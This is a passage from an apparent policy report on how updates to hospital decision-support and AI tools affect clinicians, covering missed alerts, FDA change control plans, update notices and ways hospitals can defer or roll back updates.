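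A model update is also likely to affect some patients and not others. In a similar case among the 68, a hospital's alert prompted doctors to check blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, but nobody added a new brand, Equetro, to the rule when it came on the market. Patients on other brands still triggered the alert, so doctors had no obvious reason to think it had failed for patients on Equetro. An analyst found the problem by looking at prescribing data.

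Ferrario and Hatherley are more optimistic in an invented example about a tool that advises on stroke patients. After an update, the tool recommends transferring some elderly patients more often and the pattern of its overnight alerts changes. Experienced staff notice both changes almost immediately. It is plausible that staff would notice extra recommendations this quickly. If the tool had instead recommended transfer less often for the same patients, the evidence from alerts suggests that staff could have taken much longer to notice.

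A hospital also cannot rely on the vendor to know which updates matter. The Brigham upgrade that caused the 859,182 extra alerts included a code cleanup that its programmers did not intend to affect reminders, and the hospital had considered the upgrade low-risk. The mammography project described above repeated its calibration tests after changes to the model's architecture but considered the tests redundant after corrections to coding errors. The Brigham case is a good reason to run at least a brief check after coding corrections too.

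### When clinicians notice but the fault remains

A clinician who notices a change still has to convince someone who can fix it. Users reported the antiplatelet fault almost at once, but the technical teams took nearly three weeks to find the cause and repair it. Wright and colleagues also found that users at Brigham often knew about malfunctions that the people in charge of safety and software were mostly unaware of.

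Technical staff sometimes don't believe a report that something has changed. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a hospital system where nurses' infusion pumps normally took their settings from the electronic record. Staff reported that the infusion rate had suddenly stopped transferring. The hospital had recently upgraded its record and pharmacy software, but those responsible dismissed the upgrades as a cause until someone checked the pump data. The data showed 80 to 90 failures in the previous two months and over 900 in the first two weeks of the current month, more than 40 times the earlier weekly rate. The upgrades had caused the fault, which was in data transfer rather than in a tool's advice. A complaint that a sepsis score "seems off" would probably be even easier to dismiss.

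Poor records make such disputes harder to settle. The log that staff kept by hand at Brigham showed no change to the lead rule since 2006, and the automatic log also had a fault, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that update opacity can come from bad record-keeping, and here it did, even though the rule was simple enough for anyone to read.

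Hospitals nevertheless depend heavily on clinicians to find faults. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 18 had seen an upgrade of the record software contribute to one. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, compared with 9 for ongoing testing and 6 for reviews of alert performance. Eighteen officers had little or no confidence that their procedures would prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users. The survey is a poor guide to how common faults are, because the sample was small and unrepresentative and officers who had dealt with a fault may have been keener to reply, but it is better evidence that monitoring is weak.

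### Carrying on as before

A clinician who doesn't notice a change has no reason to behave differently. If the tool has stopped giving alerts, she may miss tests it used to remind her about. The researchers counted missing alerts at Brigham but not missed tests, so how often this happened there is unknown. The 68 cases collected later included too little information to be classified by their effect on patients.

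The only evidence from clinicians on how often they would accept new errors from an updated tool comes from tools that did not change. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images in which doctors gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the software's answer. The doctor's first diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 assessments, and the doctor switched to the software's answer in 395 of them (79%). Of those 395 final diagnoses, 379 were correct.

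For updates, the most important cases are those in which the doctor was right and the software contradicted her. Based on the published counts, there were between 41 and 46 such cases, and the doctor ended up with a wrong diagnosis in 13 of them, or about three in ten. Doctors resisted wrong advice far more often than you would expect from the 79% figure. They also abandoned 33 correct diagnoses that the software had agreed with, so not every bad change of mind came from bad advice.

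This study suggests that clinicians could notice as many as 70% of a new version's errors (d = 0.7 in the formula from the previous section). At that rate, the update in the 100-case example would worsen decisions only for a clinician who had been correcting more than about 84% of the old version's errors. But 0.7 is probably too high for a busy ward. The doctors in the study had to give a diagnosis before they saw the software's, whereas a doctor who has learned to trust a tool on certain patients may no longer form her own opinion about them first. The estimate also leaves out patients whom she would have misdiagnosed anyway.

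Experienced clinicians seem less likely to defer to software that disagrees with them. When the ear software disagreed with them, professors switched to its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The gap was wider in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of an AI tool for retinal disease. Trainees changed 75% of their preliminary decisions when the tool's top prediction differed, and experts changed 43%. As argued in the previous section, an update is most dangerous for people who knew the old version well. If these people also tend to be senior, their greater willingness to overrule software may offset some of that danger, although knowing medicine well doesn't imply knowing a particular tool well.

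### Trusting too little

Clinicians can also react to a changed tool by ignoring good advice. The same two studies suggest that this leads to avoidable errors when the tool is accurate. Doctors in the ear study rejected the software's answer 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. In the retinal study, 19.5% of the decisions that participants left unchanged were errors they could have corrected by following the AI, while 3.5% were correct decisions they kept despite a wrong suggestion. Rejecting advice would be right more often with a less accurate tool, but clinicians may not know how accurate a tool is after an update.

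Participants in the retinal study also became less confident when the AI disagreed with them, which is useful if it prompts a second look. After an update, however, an unexpected output could mean either that the doctor has missed something or that the tool has got worse on this kind of patient, and she can't tell which from her drop in confidence.

An update is most likely to cause distrust by producing extra alerts. During live testing at Penda, Korom and colleagues found that thresholds set too low produced an obvious excess of alerts, which clinicians might then begin to ignore. A programming mistake could make this much worse. If a clinician acknowledged a red alert while she was still typing, the tool checked her unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Penda caught the mistake before the tool went into general use. At Brigham, the extra alerts did reach users,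 but Wright and colleagues did not report whether doctors overlooked valid reminders among the false ones or trusted the system less afterwards.

Clinicians often have good reason to dismiss an alert, so a high override rate (the share of alerts they dismiss) doesn't necessarily mean they distrust the tool. In one of the cases collected by Wright and colleagues, emergency staff kept overriding a suggestion to give insulin and typed comments such as "Patient already received insulin." They were right, because the alert had missed some of the earlier doses. Comments like these exposed 5 of the 68 malfunctions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) likewise starts from the premise that overrides have many causes. If overrides jump after an update, a hospital should read the comments before concluding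 that staff are resisting the new version.

### Relearning

Hatherley expects clinicians to relearn an updated tool, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game did, but no study in the search measured how long this takes on a ward.

The best indirect evidence on learning comes from *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025), which sorted findings from 67 papers on hospital tools by how long each tool had been in use, from the first days to 18 years. In the first six months, clinicians complained about missing instructions and lost time. From about seven months, they reported better skills with the tools and also began to question the accuracy of the data that went into them. Studies of tools two to five years old often described clinicians weighing the advice against their own judgement and rejecting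 it when the two conflicted. In one of these studies, on chemotherapy prescribing, clinicians became more "watchful" of the software's automatic actions as they gained experience.

This suggests that clinicians build up knowledge that an update can make obsolete, and that it takes them months or years. But the evidence for this sequence is weaker than it looks, because the review mostly compares different tools at different ages. A contrast between year one and year five may therefore come from differences between the tools. Very few studies looked at the same tool more than once, and none set out to track changes over time. Only 15 of the 67 studies involved machine learning or similar methods, and only 10 of the review's 70 data points came from tools more than five years old.

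Newton and colleagues found that staff had developed workarounds to get past the limitations of those older tools. They discuss workarounds only in general terms, noting that these can make up for poor design but can also lead to errors, and that studies of newer tools rarely mentioned them.

Workarounds matter for updates because they can continue after the fault that caused them is fixed. For example, nurses who know that a dosing tool's answers are too low for heavy patients might routinely round them up. If an update corrects the fault and nobody tells the nurses, they will keep rounding up and give overdoses. The review contains no case like this, but in two of its cases, changes to connected record systems disrupted the use of a tool. One was a tool for assessing the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, which was disrupted about a year after installation. The other was an insulin-dosing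 tool that had been in use for more than five years.

Support for clinicians seems to decline just as these habits form. Newton and colleagues found that no study of a tool more than two years old mentioned any part of the implementation process, such as collecting users' feedback. They take this as a sign that hospitals rarely keep up such efforts. They also found no study of how new staff learn to use a tool already in place. A doctor who joins after an update has no old habits to unlearn, but her colleagues may teach her how the old version behaved.

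## What should clinicians be told before an update, and do notices work?

Before an update, clinicians need to know which patients the tool will now treat differently, in which direction, and what they should do about it. US guidance asks makers of AI medical devices to plan how they will tell users about changes, but it isn't binding and sets no minimum notice period. Little is known about whether notices work. There is no direct comparison of clinicians who knew about a change with those who didn't, so the case for any particular kind of notice rests on indirect evidence.

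### How a predetermined change control plan works

A device maker that often retrains its software could need FDA's agreement repeatedly. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this by letting FDA review a set of planned changes once, along with the device. Congress gave FDA explicit authority over these plans in 2022, although the agency had already accepted some (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). PCCPs are fully optional, according to FDA's industry webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

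FDA has issued two final editions of its advice on what to put in a plan. The December 2024 edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current edition, from August 2025, is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). FDA's summary of the August edition lists the same three parts as the December edition, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes from it the same disclaimer that guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. The detailed advice below uses the December wording, so a maker drafting a plan now should check it against the August edition.

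One of FDA's invented examples shows how the parts fit together. An AI system in an intensive care unit watches patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan would contain:

- A description of modifications, which lists each planned change. Here it is retraining on more data to reduce false alarms. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The description should also give the expected frequency of updates, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same one.
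- A modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will carry out and test each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. The monitor's false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original version's. The protocol also covers the handling of data, the method of retraining and the update procedures, including how the maker will tell users.
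- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests deal with the risks.

Once the retrained monitor is ready, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the maker itself followed the protocol. If both are true, the maker can release the update without going back to FDA, and it records the change in its quality system. If the monitor fails a test and the maker can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the maker should record the failure and not release the update.

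Some changes fall outside the plan. If the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to claim this as a new use, because FDA never reviewed that claim. A listed change can also need a new submission if the maker departs from the protocol. In another of FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings can't rely on the plan because it has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one it promised.

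An update can pass all its tests and still be incompatible in the sense used earlier. FDA leaves the monitor's pass marks blank, so suppose the original detects 90 of 100 episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. A new version that detects 89 could pass if the study was large enough to satisfy the statistical test. But it might detect all 10 episodes that the original missed and miss 11 of the 90 that the original caught. Nurses would get no alarm in 11 cases where they used to get one. Clinicians are slow to notice missing alerts, so they would need to be told about this change, and they could not see it from the overall figures of 90 and 89.

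### What FDA suggests telling users

FDA treats communication as part of making an update safe, partly so that users will interpret the new outputs correctly. Much of its advice concerns labelling, which for software includes instructions and release notes. The label should explain that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how people should use it. FDA recommends revising the label after an update to describe the change, the data behind it and how users will learn about it, for example through a version history, and to summarise the device's current performance.

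The update procedures should also set out how the maker will tell users about any differences in performance or inputs and any known issues that the update fixes. They should explain how the update affects people who already use the product. An appendix then asks more specific questions, including:

- How will version information appear when the user looks at an output?
- How will the maker disclose known biases, and any change in them?
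- What will users learn about the population and methods behind the validation?
- If earlier patients' data are available, will the maker run them through the new version, and will it tell users where the results would differ in a clinically meaningful way?

(The appendix also asks about opting out of updates and returning to an earlier version, which are matters of deferral.)

The question about earlier patients is probably the most useful one for clinicians. A doctor who learned that the new version would have missed 11 episodes that the old one caught, most of them in patients with kidney failure, would know where to be careful. That would tell her what she needs to work safely, though it wouldn't solve update opacity, because she still wouldn't know why the outputs had changed. But FDA offers these questions as examples and notes that some won't apply to every submission. A maker could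 have a good reason not to rerun old cases, such as having no right to keep the data.

The guidance is less specific about what a good message looks like. In the intensive care monitor example, the maker updates the label and communicates with users, but FDA doesn't specify the content or timing of that communication. The ventilator software example gives a little more detail. The maker installs the update only at the hospitals it applies to, and the revised label explains how the model now accounts for local experience and how common the condition is there. FDA also recommends that labelling reflect site-specific changes, which would help a doctor who works at two hospitals if she reads the label at each.

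### What the law requires, and when

In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, so a maker can ignore most of the list above and propose something else that meets the law. The legal requirements are narrower. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the December text, lists three things the 2022 law allows FDA to require in a plan: labelling for safe use as the device changes, notification if the device does not work as the plan intended, and performance requirements for the changes. FDA can decide case by case whether to impose them. Other law requires adequate directions for use and forbids false or misleading labelling, whether or not a device has a plan.

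None of this creates a notice period. The December text contains no minimum, and the appendix only includes a question about when and how the maker will install updates. FDA also recommends that labelling leave out changes not yet in the available version, because describing them could confuse or mislead users. That makes sense for a document people consult to find out what their current software does, but a maker who wants to give a month's warning needs another channel, such as a letter or a message inside the software.

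How much notice clinicians get depends on how the hospital gets its software. If a hospital installs its own updates, staff can read any release notes that come with the new version before they switch it on. If the vendor hosts the software and updates it overnight, the revised label and the new behaviour arrive together, and clinicians get no advance notice unless the vendor has warned them separately.

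A maker's own promises may bind it more tightly than the guidance does. FDA considers it a deviation if a maker does not follow its authorised plan, and deviations would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or an injunction. A maker that commits to two weeks' notice in its plan and gives none seems to have deviated. An FDA reviewer, or a large hospital customer who can influence the plan, could therefore obtain an enforceable notice period even though no general rule provides one. However, a maker who knows this has a reason to keep its promises vague.

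The guidance also leaves out many updates. It doesn't cover device changes too small to need a new submission, which the maker must document in its own records, where clinicians don't normally see them. A supposedly low-risk upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital was followed by a flood of reminders, which shows why this is a worry. The guidance also doesn't apply to decision support that isn't a medical device, or to changes a hospital makes to its own alert thresholds. In those cases, whether clinicians hear about a change depends largely on the vendor's contract and the hospital's habits.

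Other regulators are moving in the same direction as FDA. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a final document on PCCPs for software on 6 August 2026. Al-Faruque reports that transparency is one of its five principles and that a maker's plan should explain how the maker will tell users about changes. The document advises regulators who want to adopt such plans, and the forum warns makers that countries may adopt them differently.

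The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism for high-risk systems, which carry stricter duties. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, a planned change needs no new assessment if the provider documented it in the original one. A change of intended purpose does need a new assessment, as does an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Article 13 covers transparency and instructions for use, but the instructions are for the "deployer", which for a hospital tool will normally be the hospital. Once these duties take effect, a provider could probably satisfy Article 13 even if the clinicians using the tool never heard about an update. Ferrario and Hatherley criticize the Act as too coarse, because many changes that need no new assessment still alter how a clinician ought to read the output.

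### A rule for deciding which updates to announce

Announcing every change would make the important ones easy to miss. A ward using ten tools, each with one announced update a month, would get 120 announcements a year. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for choosing which updates to announce among those that stay within the system's approved limits.

They start with a profile of the system, a list of things that matter for its safe use, such as accuracy, performance in subgroups and security. Each has an agreed method of measurement. At time t, the measurements form a list of numbers:

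m(t) = (m₁(t), m₂(t), …, mₙ(t))

The provider sorts these measurements into a few levels. In a toy example with accuracy alone, anything above 0.9 is the top level. An update that drops the system to a lower level calls for a strong response, such as a new assessment or a return to the old version. An update that leaves it on the same level is acceptable, but clinicians may still need to know about it. The provider therefore measures how far the updated system has moved from the system as first deployed, at time t₀:

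disclose the update at time tᵢ if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here Δ measures the distance between the two lists, and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance that Ferrario and Hatherley suggest is the sum of the absolute differences. The following invented figures show how it works for a tool that advises on transferring stroke patients, with a threshold of 0.10.

| Measure | At deployment | After update | Difference |
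|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients needing transfer whom the tool identifies | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Share of other patients whom it wrongly recommends for transfer | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Share of all patients over 75 whom it recommends for transfer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Total distance | | | 0.14 |

The total exceeds 0.10, so the provider must announce the update even though both of the usual accuracy measures improved. The rule's main strength is that it requires notice in such cases. But if the provider had left the third measure out of the profile, the distance would have been 0.02 and the provider would not have had to announce the update. The choice of what to measure therefore matters at least as much as the threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that there is no single correct set of measures or thresholds, and want providers to justify their choices in writing.

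That leaves a lot of discretion with the company that sells the tool, which has a reason to set a high threshold because it would then send customers fewer awkward messages. The proposal offers some protection, because a provider that stays silent would be on record as responsible for classing the update as minor, and reviewers could examine that decision later. It would be safer still if clinicians helped choose the measures, since they know which changes would take them by surprise.

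Comparing each update with the original deployment catches small changes that add up. If each update moves the system 0.03 further in the same direction, the fourth brings the total to 0.12, which exceeds the 0.10 threshold and triggers an announcement, although no single step would have. But as long as the system stays more than 0.10 from the original, every later update also triggers an announcement, even one that changes almost nothing. And if an update restores the original behaviour, the distance falls to about zero and the rule requires no announcement, although clinicians have by then learned the newer behaviour. Measuring from the last version that clinicians were told about would avoid both problems and still catch small changes that add up.

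The rule can also miss changes that cancel out, because both lists contain summary figures, and this weakness is harder to repair. Suppose an update corrects ten errors and introduces ten new ones in the same age group. Accuracy is unchanged and the distance may be close to zero, but clinicians now have ten new errors to learn. The compatibility score would detect this because it compares the two versions case by case. A hospital could use it as a second trigger and announce any update that either changes the summary measures too much or gets too many previously correct cases wrong.

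### The stroke banner

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with the hypothetical stroke tool from the previous section. It uses brain scans, the patient's age, a stroke severity score and the time since symptoms began to recommend treating the patient on site, transferring her to a specialist centre, or monitoring her and deciding later. Doctors have minutes to act and rely on their experience with the tool. After eight months, new firmware on the hospitals' CT scanners changes the images slightly. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its threshold to correct a small shift in false positives.

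Overall performance improves a little and the tool keeps its top rating. But the new training data over-represents cases from after the firmware upgrade, so the model now weighs scans of blood flow in the brain differently. It recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate severity scores, and its advice on borderline patients flips more often.

If the change crosses the threshold, Ferrario and Hatherley want the tool to display a short banner with the date of the update and a warning that "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". One tap would open a summary of which recommendations had changed, for whom, in which direction and with what likely effect on work. Managers responsible for the tool would get a fuller summary, and auditors would get a detailed log.

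The warning is well placed, since the doctor sees it while she is using the tool. But "may differ" leaves her unsure whether to expect more transfers or fewer, and a doctor treating a stroke is unlikely to tap for details. A banner that read "now recommends transfer more often for patients over 75" would be about as short and would make the direction clear. Ideally she would also learn from it whether the extra transfers proved right in testing. If they did, she should resist the urge to overrule them. If nobody knows, she should give more weight to her own judgement.

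The banner is also meant to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the example, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update follows the tool's advice to monitor a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the tool stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that this doctor knew about a change made four days earlier. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that a record of who received and acknowledged the notice would provide the missing evidence.

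A recorded click proves that the update notice appeared on a clinician's screen, but she may have dismissed it to get to the scan. If investigators treat the click as proof that she understood, the record mainly shifts blame from the provider and the hospital to the person with the least time and the least control over the update. The record would be better used to find out who hasn't seen the notice, so that someone can speak to them before their next shift.

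The rule and the banner are both untested. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and thresholds to future work, along with the question of how different kinds of disclosure affect how people use a tool.

### A notice for a sepsis score

Their suggestions and FDA's overlap a good deal. Both include changes in performance and known problems. FDA adds version information beside the output, and Ferrario and Hatherley add changes in how often the tool gives each recommendation, along with a reason for the update in plain language. Applied to an update like the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the two lists suggest a notice that answers these questions:

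| What a clinician would ask | What the notice should contain |
|---|---|
| What has changed? | The tool uses a new model, which predicts sepsis under a different definition. |
| Can I read the score as I did before? | No. A score of 40 has a new meaning, and the hospital has set a new alert threshold. |
| How far can I trust an alert here? | The share of sepsis cases the new version caught at this hospital, and the share of its alerts that were right |
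| Where should I be more careful? | Any group of patients in whom the new version misses cases that the old one caught |
| Which version am I looking at? | A version number and date next to the score |
| What if it seems wrong? | The name of someone who will look into it |

The vendor can't answer all of these questions. The threshold needed to catch the same share of cases varied widely between hospitals, so an average across customers would mislead staff at some of them. The answers about trust and about patients who need more care depend on local data, which a hospital can collect by running both versions on the same patients. A vendor's release notes can therefore supply only part of the notice clinicians need, and someone at the hospital has to write the rest.

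### Notice to the hospital and notice to the clinician

A hospital and its clinicians therefore need different notices at different times. The hospital needs notice early enough to test the new version, set a threshold and find the patients for whom it performs worse. Clinicians can do little with a technical document weeks ahead, and may have forgotten it by the time the update arrives. They need a short message near the day of the change and a reminder when they first see an output from the new version. Staff who work mainly nights or were on leave may not see the new version's output until weeks later, so a banner that disappears after a fixed period would miss some of them. Keeping the banner up until each user has seen it would avoid this.

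A notice can get lost at each step along the way. The earlier formula for the change in correct decisions, 11 × (1 − c) − 6 × (1 − d), shows how much this could matter. Suppose that experienced staff were already correcting 80% of the old version's errors (c = 0.8), and that they notice 30% of the new errors without a notice (d = 0.3) and 90% with one (d = 0.9). These are guesses, but the arithmetic is instructive:

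- A clinician who has not seen the notice makes 2.0 fewer correct decisions per 100 cases after the update.
- A clinician who has read and remembered it makes 1.6 more.

The notice has to reach about 56% of these clinicians for the average to break even. Suppose the vendor's records show that it notified every hospital, but each hospital forwards the message to 80% of its staff, and half of those read it and remember it on shift. The notice then reaches 40%, and the average clinician still makes about 0.6 fewer correct decisions per 100 cases.

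The example also assumes a specific notice. A message that only announces an update and warns that results may vary doesn't specify which cases to check, so it would do little to raise d. It could also lead clinicians to reject accurate outputs more often, which the formula leaves out. In the study of ear images, doctors were usually wrong when they rejected the software's answer, so a vague warning could do more harm than no notice at all.

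### Do notices change what clinicians do?

Clinicians at Penda Health often didn't press the button to see the first version's feedback, which is some reason to prefer update notices that appear automatically. Release notes on a vendor's website take even more effort to reach and don't concern a particular patient, so most clinicians probably don't read them. Even a notice that appears automatically may hold their attention less well than the feedback from Penda's later version, because it is about the software rather than the patient in front of them.

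A banner about an update would also compete for attention with the alerts that staff already dismiss. This supports announcing only updates above some threshold, though nobody has shown where that threshold should be.

Notices also can't warn about effects that the sender doesn't know of. A notice before the Brigham upgrade could have told staff the date of the upgrade, but not the mistake in it. Even the date could have been useful, because staff who know that something has changed, and when, are more likely to connect a strange output with its cause and persuade someone to investigate.

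A hospital could test its own notices fairly easily the next time it updates a tool, by showing a banner to a random half of its wards and sending the other half only the usual email. A week later, it could ask clinicians in both groups which patients the update affects, and compare the two groups' decisions on those patients. Counting opened emails would be easier, but it would not show whether clinicians who read and understood the notice still remembered it on their next shift.

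## Can a hospital or clinician put off an update?

A hospital can usually put off an update to software it installs itself. If the vendor hosts the tool, the hospital can wait only if the vendor lets it, and an individual clinician can rarely keep an old version. FDA's guidance does not change this, because it deals with deferral only in questions for manufacturers.

### What FDA asks makers

Predetermined change control plans let a maker carry out listed changes without a new review. The appendix to FDA's December 2024 guidance on these plans suggests questions about updates for a maker to consider. They include whether installation is automatic or manual, whether users can review the labelling before they install an update or can opt out of it, and whether there are criteria or a plan for rollback, which means returning devices to an earlier version.

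A maker could answer that updates install automatically everywhere, that nobody can opt out and that it has no plan for rollback. FDA might object if it thought a particular device was unsafe on those terms, but the guidance "does not establish any rights for any person", so it doesn't entitle a hospital to a different answer. FDA's question about opting out also gives two alternatives, and a maker offers one of them if it lets users read the new label and then installs the update regardless.

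If a maker promises an opt-out or a notice period in its authorised plan, FDA can hold it to that promise. Because the plan is between the maker and FDA, a hospital could complain to FDA about a broken promise but probably couldn't enforce the plan itself. A hospital that wants a dependable right to defer updates therefore needs one in its contract.

The right to defer an update should cover whole versions, not individual changes. If a plan lists four changes and hospitals can refuse any of them, there are 16 possible combinations. FDA wants the maker to compare each change separately with the unmodified device and to describe the effect of all four together, which covers only 6 of the 16, counting the unmodified device. FDA also wants the maker to discuss how the changes affect one another, but a hospital that accepted only the first and third could be running a combination that nobody had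 tested. It is safer to stay on the complete old version for a time and then move to a complete newer one.

### Four ways to wait

A hospital can combine these methods, for example by running a new version silently and then releasing it to one ward. The times are rough estimates because they depend on the tool and the number of patients.

| Method | What the hospital can learn | Time | What it needs from the vendor |
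|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed version | Problems that other hospitals report | As long as the vendor supports the old version | Support and security fixes for the old version |
| Run the new version in silent mode | Local accuracy, alert numbers, and patients on whom the versions disagree | Days for alert numbers, often months for accuracy | Both versions running on live data |
| Release to one ward or site first | How staff respond to the new version | Several weeks | Different versions in different places |
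| Roll back after release | Whether a problem goes away with the old version | Minutes to days | A working copy of the old version |

Keeping a fixed version takes the least work, but a hospital that does nothing else relies on others to find faults. If every hospital waits for another to go first, nobody finds them. A fixed version may also behave differently over time, because patients and equipment change.

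Silent mode teaches a hospital much more. It can count alerts within days, which would be enough to spot something like the tripled recall rate that followed the mammography update. Accuracy takes longer because it depends on the number of patients who turn out to have the condition. To estimate the share of cases that a version catches, p, to within a margin m (with 95% confidence), the hospital needs roughly

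n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

If the version catches about 80% of sepsis cases and the hospital wants a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 246 sepsis cases. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month would take about a year to collect them, and a group of hospitals with 200 a month would take about five weeks. For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the cases, the same precision would take ten times as long. A margin of 10 points needs only 61 cases, so a small hospital can find out fairly soon whether an update is much worse, but it would need longer to find out whether the update is slightly worse.

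The hospital can run the new version on stored records, which may take days instead of months and gives a first guess at a suitable alert threshold. But stored records don't show whether the live data will reach the tool correctly, so a short silent trial is still worthwhile.

Neither method shows how clinicians will respond to the new outputs, so some of them have to use the updated tool. Penda Health found its loop of repeated red alerts during live testing. A silent trial could easily have missed the loop because it depended on how clinicians responded to the alerts. If a hospital starts with one ward, that ward may not resemble the others. An intensive care unit has more staff per patient than a general ward and can cope with more false alarms. Staff who volunteer to go first will probably also be more tolerant of the tool than their colleagues.

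Rollback limits the damage from a fault that the other methods missed. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) discusses two such faults in tools that continue to learn after installation. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model overwrites something it had learned and its performance suddenly drops. The other is data poisoning, in which an attacker feeds the model bad data and corrupts all its later outputs. Returning to the previous version might not undo poisoning that began several updates ago, which is a reason to keep more than one old copy.

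Rollback can also fail if the old version cannot accept data from a new scanner or recognise new drug codes, and it can reopen a security hole that the update closed. A rollback changes the software's behaviour again, so clinicians need notice of it as much as they needed notice of the update.

### How treatment distorts the comparison

A silent trial can bias the comparison between the old and new versions in favour of the silent one. Clinicians act on alerts from the live version, and if their treatment works, the patient never develops the predicted condition. A useful alert then looks like a false alarm in the record.

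Suppose the old and new versions each flag 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 patients are flagged by both. In each group of 100, 40% would deteriorate without an alert, so the versions are equally good. Clinicians see only the old version's alerts, and their treatment prevents half of the deteriorations in that group.

| Flagged by | Patients | Would deteriorate without an alert | Deteriorate in fact |
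|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| Old version only | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| New version only | 40 | 16 | 16 |

In the records, 20 of the 100 patients flagged by the old version deteriorated, compared with 28 of the 100 flagged by the new one. The new version looks much better only because nobody acted on the alerts that it alone produced. If the hospital switched to the new version and ran the old one silently, the bias would reverse. The four health systems that switched to Epic's second sepsis model did this, so any sepsis that the new model's alerts prevented would have made it look worse than it was.

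The distortion can also favour the live version. Some definitions of sepsis rely partly on whether a doctor ordered antibiotics and blood cultures. An alert that prompts those orders can make the patient count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct.

Retraining can build the same error into the next version. Hatherley and Sparrow mention a well-known model that classed asthma patients with pneumonia as low risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its training data. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated these patients more intensively, so fewer of them died. A vendor that retrains a tool on records from hospitals already using it could make a similar mistake, since patients saved by its alerts look low risk in those records.

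A hospital can reduce the problem by asking clinicians to review a sample of charts without knowing which version flagged each patient. They would use only information from before the alert to judge whether the patient was already getting worse at that point. This is slow, but the hospital can save effort by reviewing mainly the patients on whom the versions disagree.

### Who should decide

Patients usually have more than one clinician, so letting each clinician choose whether to defer an update can put the same patient's clinicians on different versions. If 30% of a hospital's doctors keep the old version and the rest take the new one, two doctors picked at random will be on different versions 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). When one of them hands over a patient with "a sepsis score of 40", the other may misread the score. A sepsis alert also goes to whichever nurse or doctor is looking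 after the patient, so it isn't clear whose preference should count for that kind of tool. Individual choice still has some appeal, because the clinicians who know the old version best have the most to lose from a change.

Letting each clinician decide whether to put off an update causes less trouble for a tool that one person uses alone, such as software that suggests measurements to a radiologist before she writes her report. Even then, colleagues who compare this year's scan with last year's need to know which version produced each measurement.

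It makes more sense for a department to hold the right to defer an update if the tool is used only there. Radiologists, for example, share scanners and can review errors together. A sepsis score is different because patients move from the emergency department to a ward and perhaps to intensive care. If those departments used different versions, a patient's score could jump when she moved, even if her condition had not changed. The hospital should therefore decide for such a tool, or the whole hospital group should if staff and patients often move between its hospitals.

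Many US hospitals already have a body that could decide whether to put off an update. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report a national survey in which 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. Department leaders were accountable in 60% and IT staff in 41%. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable party, and a quarter named four. Sharing accountability may bring useful expertise to an evaluation, but it could also leave nobody with clear authority to stop an update. A workable arrangement would let any department ask for a delay and give one named person or committee the power to grant it.

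### Variation over time and between sites

If some hospitals defer an update and others install it, the same patient data can give different outputs at two hospitals on the same day. Hatherley and Sparrow call this kind of difference between sites synchronic variation, and distinguish it from diachronic evolution, in which a tool's output for the same data changes over time. They are mainly concerned with copies of a tool that gradually drift apart as each learns from its own hospital's patients, but deferral produces the same kind of variation more simply.

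Deferral therefore replaces one kind of variation with the other. Staff who work only at a hospital that defers see fewer changes, but a doctor who works at two hospitals may see more. If each hospital made four updates a year on different dates, she would have eight changes to keep track of.

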